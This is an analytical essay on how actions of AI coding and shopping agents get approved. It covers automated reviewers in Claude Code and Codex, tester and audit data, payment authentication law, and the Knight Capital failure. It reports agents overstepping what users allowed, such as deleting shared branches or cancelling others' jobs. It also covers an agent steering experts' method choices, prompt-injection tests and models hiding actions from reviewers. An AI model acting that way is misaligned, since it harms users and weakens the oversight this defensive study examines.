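Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, mainly for people who would otherwise skip approval prompts. At the time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments.

The agent reads files and edits those in its project without review, since developers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks each one against a list of dangerous actions and against what the user asked for. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking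 the user for approval.

Automated review is meant to catch mostly ordinary misunderstandings. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user allowed.

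Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that month, gives test results for both kinds of error. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and it let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%).

With nine misses in a sample of only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

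In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The reviewer can't tell from a command alone whether the user wants data deleted, though the command may show that it will be. A user who reads the approval prompt can often settle the question at once. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and that it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

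OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April. Of the 720 actions in the snapshot that crossed the sandbox boundary, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so three interruptions replaced 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that leaves the sandbox's limits in place. A user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only that exact action and only one retry, which is a form of binding. (All this assumes that a refused action really stops, which not all agent software ensures.)

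In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. The tests used synthetic cases, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's result on real ones. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, examines only requests to act outside the sandbox, and doesn't protect against a model that deliberately conceals what it is doing.

If nearly every request is harmless, even an excellent reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rates that companies quote as evidence of fatigue don't by themselves show that users are inattentive. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March post and 97% according to its August post, while OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1%. To tell attentive users from inattentive ones, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

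### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this in an experiment reported with the August announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

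| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the two catch totals and the two figures for commands that only one side caught. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human review to auto mode therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed command could do.

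The testers were least useful on the commands that auto mode wrongly let through. They refused six of these 116 commands, whereas about sixteen refusals (13.6%) would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's. Some commands were presumably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

This calculation applies to people who see every prompt. The experiment didn't test what they would do if the automated reviewer handled the routine requests and passed on only a few doubtful ones. Someone who gets three prompts a day might read them much more carefully than someone who gets a hundred.

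In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. We would expect this drop from approval fatigue, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have included a larger share of people who click quickly.

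But fatigue explains only part of the result. Early in the session, the testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. With shorter sessions, people might catch about 17% of them, which is still far below the automated reviewer's rate.

The testers' situation probably explains some of the rest. A command that destroys a test project does no harm to the tester, who might reasonably assume that a study environment is safe. An engineer who sees the same command aimed at her company's live database has much more reason to stop. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many overeager actions. On balance, the experiment probably underestimates what attentive engineers would catch on their own systems, though they would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match auto mode.

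Anthropic also tested its own product and published the result while making that product the default. The announcement gives no figures for how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same experiment, so auto mode's high catch rate could in principle come from blocking too much. The 0.4% from March makes that unlikely, but it came from an earlier test on employees' sessions.

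In March, the reviewer caught 83% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help. In August, it caught 89% of dangerous commands, which were replacements that a careful reader should have recognised as dangerous. Because the tests used different kinds of actions, the higher rate doesn't show that the reviewer improved.

### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

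Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what to do, and it normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan.

The difference suggests that people do review what the agent shows them when they know the subject. A developer who knows the customers can tell that a plan to "remove customers who haven't logged in since 2023" has the wrong goal. To judge the matching database command, she also has to work out what it will do on this particular system. She also sees the plan while she is deciding what the agent should work on, whereas the command usually interrupts her while she is doing something else.

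The 39% refusal rate shows that people take an interest in plans, but not how often they would notice a serious risk in one. A user might reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or uses an unfamiliar library. The button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", so a refusal is a normal part of the conversation. Nobody has reported a test in which researchers planted dangerous plans among good ones.

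Another experiment raises doubt about how independent that judgement is. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked experienced analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Mediafax. Fifty of the analysts used Claude Code. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options and instructed the agent to favour it and argue for it without distorting the data.

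The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Yet 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more directly on the numbers. But if an agent can persuade experts this easily about method, a user who approves its plan may be adding less independent judgement than it seems.

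Because a plan leaves details open, a person can judge the aim while an automated reviewer checks the commands that follow. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, similarly suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting a task, then apply permission rules that depend on each action's risk.

Claude Code already lets users approve the agent's aim and give up personal review of most of its steps in a single choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the agent presents its plan for approval, one option reads "Yes, and use auto mode". Users can instead choose to approve each edit by hand.

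### Harm in real sessions

The testers worked on a project that didn't matter to them, so Anthropic also studied real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

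These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison could be distorted if the system flags one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. The same percentages would then mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and about seven in auto mode. Without the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode, nobody can tell which mode did more harm per session.

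The users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious, and could contain more harm even if the manual checks worked well. The real-use data are compatible with a large advantage for auto mode, but they can't establish its size, or even rule out that the difference comes from the kinds of work people do in each mode.

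### What outsiders have tested

Anthropic also commissioned two outside groups. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks testing the reviewer with synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks matters most because it suggests Anthropic did more than fix the examples it had received.

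The other group, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's current models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review switched on.

That result is weak evidence for auto mode, because the same Claude models gave way in only 0.09% of attempts on average when they ran in bypass mode without the reviewer. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The result reflects the difference between two companies' models more than the value of automated review. It also predates a new version of OpenAI's reviewer.

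No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with the 1,053 testers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) comes close to an independent test of auto mode, which it includes as one of several comparison systems. But it uses an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another developer's model as the agent, so it tests Anthropic's rules and software without the model that normally applies them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with an assistant that asks when unsure and with rules that users write in advance. Its participants supervise 18 actions in a simulated day of e-mail, appointments and travel, which is a different task from reading commands in a coding session.

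There is also little research on why developers approve or reject agents' requests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. A designer can't tell from a catch rate of 13.6% alone whether people don't read the command, don't understand it, or assume that something else will prevent the damage, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

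### The new default and the checks people kept

On 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the extra computation it requires. Users who had already chosen another default might see a single prompt about switching. Users on the Enterprise plan and the major cloud platforms at first had to turn auto mode on themselves, but a later version of Claude Code made it the built-in default for their interactive sessions too. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

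The evidence doesn't cover this last step. Anthropic notes that its published data concern only Claude Code. In a coding project, a developer can test the result and often restore an earlier version, but an assistant that works with someone's messages may do things that nobody can undo.

The consultant Jeroen Vonk had already chosen auto mode, knowing what it did and accepting the risk. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) points out that the new setting is different because a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Someone who installs Claude Code now may never have decided to let a model review commands in their place.

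What that person loses depends on what they would have done otherwise. In the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, an automated reviewer adds a check where there was almost none. It is probably also an improvement for users who approved prompts without reading them. But for the minority who read prompts carefully, it removes a check that may have worked, unless they change the setting back.

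The commercial reasons for the change are clear. According to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Managers are likely to find that figure persuasive, but it doesn't measure the effect of auto mode, because people who choose it may already have been more productive.

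In recent versions, people who still approve commands manually see the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" in many command prompts. Choosing it approves the command and ends most of the prompts that would have followed. The option appears just when the prompt is most annoying, which gives people a reason to give up manual approval.

Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The user therefore has to recognise such a change and switch modes before the agent makes it. An experienced engineer can do that, but a beginner may not know that a settings file controls the live website.

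Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's account, and all of them are enthusiastic, but they still review some kinds of work themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The engineer at Gusto goes back to checking by hand when the agent works directly on live infrastructure.

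The software supports such exceptions. For example, a team can add a rule that requires a person's approval before code leaves a developer's machine, while auto mode handles the rest. If the rule covers only a few serious actions, the person gets few prompts and is more likely to read them. In Anthropic's study of agents built by outside customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a checkpoint for those alone would rarely interrupt people. These actions are hard to identify in advance, however, because a general command line offers many ways to make the same deletion.

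Teams can also review actions after allowing them, but few seem to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Auto mode improves on one weakness in the Replit case, where the user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze all changes. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything, the automated reviewer treats that instruction as a reason to block a deployment. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and the software may lose it when shortening the history of a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a rule that denies the action, which applies in every mode.

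## Payments and agent software that tie an approval to one action

Codex's one-retry approvals are a recent example of tying an approval to one action. European law has required something similar for many everyday payments since September 2019. Banks have to report fraud, so there are several years of figures on how well the requirement works.

### One payment, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment providers must carry out strong customer authentication. The payer confirms a payment with at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

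Article 5 ties the code to the payment. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Suppose a customer owes a plumber €240 and pays from her bank's app:

1. She enters the amount and the plumber's account number.
2. The app shows her both and asks her to confirm.
3. She confirms with her fingerprint, which unlocks a secret key stored on the phone.
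4. The phone calculates `code = F(key, amount, payee, n)`, where n is a number that belongs to this payment alone.
5. The bank checks the code against the payment it is about to make. If they match, it sends the money and marks the code as used.

If malicious software changes €240 to €2,400 on the way to the bank, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. Sending the original order a second time also fails, because the bank has already accepted its code. If the customer puts the phone down without answering, there is no code, so the plumber doesn't get paid.

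This is only one way to do it. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission (2018) deliberately leaves the technology open and mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to calculate the code.

An approval is tied less closely to each payment when it covers many at once. A company that pays its staff from a single file needs only one code, specific to the total and to the list of payees. A question submitted to the EBA describes files with thousands of account numbers, more than anyone is likely to read before approving. As Article 5 is worded, the code doesn't have to depend on how the total is divided among the payees, although the provider must separately protect the payment details from tampering.

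### When the payer doesn't have to approve

The regulation also lets providers skip strong authentication in certain cases, including these:

| Payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | up to €50, and at most €150 in total or five payments in a row since the last authentication |
| Small online payment | up to €30, and at most €100 in total or five payments in a row |
| To a trusted payee | the payer used strong authentication to put the payee on a list |
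| Recurring | same amount and same payee; the payer authenticated the first one |
| Low risk | up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

The trusted-payee list and the recurring payment are both standing permissions, but the recurring payment is much narrower because it fixes the amount. The low-risk exemption uses an automated reviewer that scores each payment in real time and checks for warning signs such as unusual spending, a strange location or malicious software on the device.

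Under the low-risk exemption, a provider can skip authentication for online card payments of up to €100 only if its fraud rate for such payments is at or below 0.13%. The limit is 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and 0.01% for payments of up to €500. The calculation includes exempted payments, so a bank that exempts too many fraudulent ones risks losing the exemption. Auditors check the method and the reported rates every year. Coding agents have no comparable requirement, since a user can allow every command on the first day, whatever the agent's record.

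In 2024, payers used strong authentication for about 77% of electronic bank transfers by value, but for only 40% of electronic card payments by number, according to the EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Contactless payment explains most of the gap. People approve large payments one at a time but mostly don't authenticate small purchases such as coffee.

### Fraud that binding stops, and fraud that passes through it

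Payment fraud in the European Economic Area totaled €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Bank transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud and cards for €1.3 billion.

Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, payments without it had three times the fraud rate by value. These comparisons aren't experiments, because providers choose which payments to exempt and criminals look for payments that will escape the check. But providers are supposed to exempt the safer payments, which should lower the fraud rate among payments without authentication, and that rate is still higher. Authentication probably prevents card fraud, though the figures can't separate the effect of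 requiring two proofs of identity from the effect of tying the approval to one payment.

For bank transfers the pattern is reversed, with more fraud among the authenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that are exempt from authentication. Many go between a customer's own accounts or through secure company systems, where a thief has little to gain. But transfers exempted because the payee was trusted had a higher fraud rate than transfers overall.

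The larger problem is that a payer can be tricked into approving the wrong payment. For example, a caller might claim to be from the bank's security team and persuade a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. She reads the amount and the payee, and unlike the testers who clicked through dangerous commands, she may read every word before approving the payment with her fingerprint. The bank then carries out exactly what she approved.

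Such deception made up 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Given the totals, it grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud stayed near €0.7 billion, so nearly all of the increase came from payments that customers had been talked into making. Customers also bore around 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers. The ECB (2025) said in its press release on the report that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that new measures are needed against the manipulation of payers.

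Newer totals cover only the euro area. Fraud there came to €1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, up 6% on the year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). In the second half it reached €1.9 billion, up 8%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). Over that half, transfer fraud rose by about 15%, while card fraud fell slightly.

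Since October 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to offer to check, before the payer approves a payment, whether the payee's name matches the account. This can reveal that the account is in a stranger's name, but it won't help a payer who already believes the stranger's story.

### A buyer who signs in advance

Article 5 assumes that someone is there to check the amount and the payee. An AI agent shopping for its user may find the right product while she is asleep, from a shop she has never heard of, at a price nobody knew when she gave the instruction.

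Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. The first version had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the basket and the payment. The current specification has a checkout mandate, which covers what the buyer is purchasing, and a linked payment mandate. More than 60 companies supported AP2 at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

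If the buyer is present, a purchase goes roughly like this, following the account of version 0.2 by the software company Eco:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a checkout with the items and the price.
2. The buyer looks at the checkout and signs the two mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details, and to the card network if there is one. They verify it, and the agent receives a credential for the payment.
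4. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop verifies that the checkout is the one it created, and starts the payment.
5. Both sides get receipts, which they can produce in a dispute.

The documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's full checkout, including the shop's signature. The buyer's side therefore signs a checkout the shop has already signed. If the shop later raises the price or the agent swaps an item, the signatures no longer match the checkout. This binds the approval in the sense of Article 5 and covers the contents of the basket as well as the amount and the payee.

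A buyer who will be absent at the time of purchase signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy a particular running shoe the moment it goes on sale. Her limits might be that model in size 40, at most €120, from one of three shops, before the end of November. According to Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?*, the agent later assembles a basket that fits the limits, and the shop checks that the buyer's authorisation is still valid and covers the basket.

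In the first case, the shop can check that the purchase is the one the buyer approved. In the second, it can only check that the purchase falls within the range she approved without seeing any specific purchase. Suppose the agent pays €119 for a pair that the shop won't take back. Every signature is valid, and she never mentioned returns, but she might have refused the purchase if she had seen it first.

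An open mandate is therefore a standing permission, much like the automated limits that trading firms place on orders nobody reviews individually. It is a far better one than an allow-rule for every command that begins with `python`, because it names the goods and the shops and it runs out. How much it protects depends on how tightly the buyer draws it. A price limit also does little if the agent may buy ten pairs, or if the shop can read the limit and set its price just below it. (The mandates use a format that can hide selected details from a recipient, which could help with the price.)

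Mandates also help settle disputes after a purchase. A signed limit shows whether the agent exceeded its instructions, and so who should pay. According to the identity company Descope, the card issuer can see from the payment mandate whether a person was present, so it could examine purchases more closely when no one was. The buyer still doesn't check the basket before the agent pays, but a refund may be enough if the mistake is small, such as the wrong pair of shoes.

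### Where the law and the card networks stand

Present European rules have no obvious place for a buyer who is absent when her software agent pays. The payer must be aware of the amount and payee, but neither is settled when she gives the agent its instructions. The recurring-payment exemption requires the same amount and payee each time. The closest arrangement covers card payments where the final sum is unknown, as at a petrol pump. The payer consents to the exact amount that the bank may block, and the authentication code is specific to that amount. That works for a price ceiling, but the payer at the pump still knows whom she is paying.

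An agent could stay within the €30 small-payment exemption, but real purchases may be too large. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200. The figure is second-hand, but it would have to be far too high for the true average to be under €30. The low-risk exemption covers payments up to €500, but only if the provider's software doesn't flag the purchase as unusual, which it might if a machine made it at night.

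Another possible route is the merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), in which the payer authenticates a mandate once and the merchant later takes the money without involving the payer again. Subscriptions often work this way. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase won't qualify under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, because the agent buys at the customer's request and the merchant therefore hasn't initiated the payment. A standing mandate given to the merchant itself would still be allowed. This is one analyst's reading, based on the position that the EU's member governments adopted in the Council.

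The new regulation may also take until August or September 2028 to apply. In September 2026, a consultant quoted in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) expected ratification in November or December, with the rules applying 21 months later. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

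The card networks are at a similar stage. EMVCo, which maintains their shared technical standards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

It is still hard to say who should bear the cost of an AI agent's mistake. Under current European rules, authenticating a payment moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the card issuer. Mekkaoui, in *Chargebacks*, asks how an issuer can verify a purchase that no human consciously made. A customer who says she never wanted a pair of shoes may be telling the truth, even though the shop may also be right that she signed for them.

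### Whether agent software obeys the answer

A bank doesn't pay without receiving a valid code. Agent software varies more, and until recently there was little evidence on whether an action stops when a person refuses it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit of AI models, the frameworks developers use to build a harness, and finished workflows that people had shared online.

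They tested two obligations. A refused action must not happen, even if something reverses it later. An approved action must be completed within a set number of turns, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. At any moment the work still owed to the user is

`pending = approved in the latest decision − already completed`

| What the team tested | Refused actions carried out | Approved actions left undone |
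|---|---|---|
| Three AI models | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| CrewAI, a framework, resuming after a pause | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| Public workflows on n8n, an automation platform | 4 of 59 | none, because the team counted only workflows that acted on approval |

The team tested GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 in a simulated online shop, where the models used tools to cancel orders, change addresses and exchange goods. The team picked 100 situations that seemed likely to cause trouble. In some, the customer approved one action and rejected another, or gave an approval that had to remain valid through several turns of other conversation. Each model went through every situation twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The team then checked the shop's records to see what had changed, so a model couldn't pass by claiming to have done the work.

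GPT-6.1-Sol left four approvals unfinished and Claude Haiku 5.5 left three. Some of these look like mistakes, such as when GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled an order and then requested approval again for a second cancellation that the customer had already approved. Others are defensible, such as when it requested confirmation of a price difference in an exchange. Larger repeat tests with approvals only gave almost the same result, with the models completing 3,232 of 3,300.

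No model carried out a refused action, even in 72 further runs where the team added pressure such as an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier, broader consent. This is encouraging, but for each model, zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. The added pressures were also ordinary business ones, and an attacker who plants instructions in a customer's message might be more effective.

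Most of the failures came from the ordinary software around the models. CrewAI recorded that the user had approved an action, but after certain kinds of pause it never put the action back in the queue, so nothing happened. The 672 runs repeat 37 distinct actions under different conditions, and the same scheduling fault appears repeatedly, so the 50% failure rate doesn't mean that CrewAI users lose half their approvals. When the team repaired the fault in a copy of the software, all 672 approved actions went through.

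Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar fault. When a user approved two cancellations in one combined reply, the software carried out only one of them. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but never when the user approved the cancellations in separate replies.

Losing an approval can do as much harm as ignoring a refusal. Someone who has approved the cancellation of two orders will reasonably stop watching them, so if the software loses the second approval, that order ships without the person noticing.

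Agno, another framework, had the opposite problem in a simulated bank. A customer approved a transfer on condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. While the transfer was on hold, another authorised payment went out and used up the margin. Agno then resumed and made the transfer anyway, in all four approved test cases with each of the three models. In a related test, the customer withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, and the software made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message. (The team had to adapt the set-up for two of the models.)

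The binding in Article 5 would not have stopped the transfer that took the customer's balance below the reserve. The amount and payee were exactly what she had approved, but her balance had changed since then.

In the audit, software carried out an action after a refusal only in the n8n workflows. From 5,606 public workflows, the team selected 100 with approval steps that seemed possible to interpret, and 59 of these allowed a fair comparison between "Approve" and "Reject". The test used no AI model. The team fixed the content in advance and intercepted outgoing requests so that nothing reached a real customer.

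Three of the four faulty workflows waited for a person to respond, then went ahead even if the person had rejected the action. They sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post. The fourth followed its branch for rejections, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the record. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it. All four would pass an inspection that checked only whether an approval step existed.

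Four in 59 is 6.8%. Even if the 59 were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Deng and colleagues say their results don't estimate how common such faults are in real use. They chose risky situations, ran everything in copies or simulations, and sometimes repeated one fault hundreds of times. Their results do show that each fault exists and can be reproduced. Anyone who relies on a "Reject" button can run the same test by pressing it and checking whether the action happened.

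### A grant that works once

One engineering answer is to tie each approval to one action. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) specify such a design for transfers, software releases and other high-risk actions. They work for a Chinese security company and so have a commercial interest in the idea, but the audit independently found the problems that the design responds to.

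Take a transfer of €5,000 that a customer allows only if €10,000 stays in her account:

1. The agent writes out the complete action, with the amount, both accounts and every other detail filled in.
2. A separate program compares it with the customer's instructions and the bank's rules, and lists the evidence it needs. Here that might be her approval of this exact transfer and a recent balance.
3. If every item is valid, the program records a positive decision, and the system can issue an execution grant for that one transfer.
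4. Just before the money moves, the system checks the grant again. The action must be unchanged, the grant must not have expired, the customer must not have withdrawn it, and the balance must still be high enough.
5. The system marks the grant as used, in the same indivisible step in which it accepts it.

The fourth step would stop the transfer in the Agno case, because it checks the balance a second time. The fifth prevents two copies of a program from both using the same approval. Wu and colleagues tested a small prototype by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The prototype covers a single kind of transfer and keeps its grants in memory, and they don't claim it is ready for real use.

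The design treats silence as a refusal. It distinguishes evidence that is missing, expired, unknown or contradictory, but none of these counts as approval. If the customer is asleep, the transfer waits or lapses. This is usually safer than going ahead without an answer, but not always. If the agent needs approval to block a stolen card, a thief could keep using the card overnight, so whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance which protective actions need no approval.

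A grant also doesn't ensure that the approved action is carried out. It would not have made CrewAI run the approved actions it dropped, though a list of unused grants would show that work was outstanding. It can't help a customer who has been deceived into approving a transfer, because the design takes her stated intent as given. A system could also issue grants automatically for any purchase within an absent buyer's limits, in which case each grant would cover one exact basket that no person had seen.

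In the n8n workflows, a grant would help only if the service that publishes the post required one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their specification can't guarantee this, because it depends on how a company sets up its systems, including whether an agent can use another login to bypass the grant.

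## Securities trading without human approval of each order

Computer programs send many of the orders for US shares, and nobody approves each one before it reaches the market. If a person took ten seconds to check an order, the price the trader wanted might be gone. US law doesn't require this approval, but it does require brokers to run automatic checks on every order, using limits that people set in advance.

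### How people left the path of an order

An order to buy shares once went through a broker, who could ask whether the customer really meant 10,000 shares. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalls in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that electronic trading systems spread quickly in the late 1990s. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, let the new systems operate under the rules for brokers, without the full requirements for an exchange.

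Brokers also began to let large customers trade under the broker's own identifier, the code that tells an exchange which member is trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes how this worked. Some customers' orders still passed through the broker's computers. Others bypassed them, and in the extreme case, known as "naked" access, orders reached the market without even an automatic check. Customers could trade faster and more cheaply and keep their strategies confidential. Some brokers simply relied on a customer's assurance that it had suitable controls, although the broker remained legally responsible for every trade.

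Suppose a share is on sale for $20.00 on one exchange while a buyer on another offers $20.02. Whoever buys on the first and sells on the second earns two cents a share. If only 500 shares are available at $20.00, they go to the first order that arrives. A program can send an order within a few thousandths of a second. If a trader has to read the proposed order first and clicks "approve" three seconds later, the shares will probably be gone.

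Gwern's argument about speed concerned work that takes longer when it has to wait for a person. Here, a firm that waits loses the trade. If one firm required human approval of every order, its competitors would take these trades, and about as many unapproved orders would reach the market as before. The argument is much weaker for slow investors. A pension fund that plans to hold shares for ten years can wait for a person to approve the purchase, then let a program split it into small orders.

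### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, reconstructs how one morning's trading cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg had once done this, counting the shares traded and stopping when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

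In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the code in stages to the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check.

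At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

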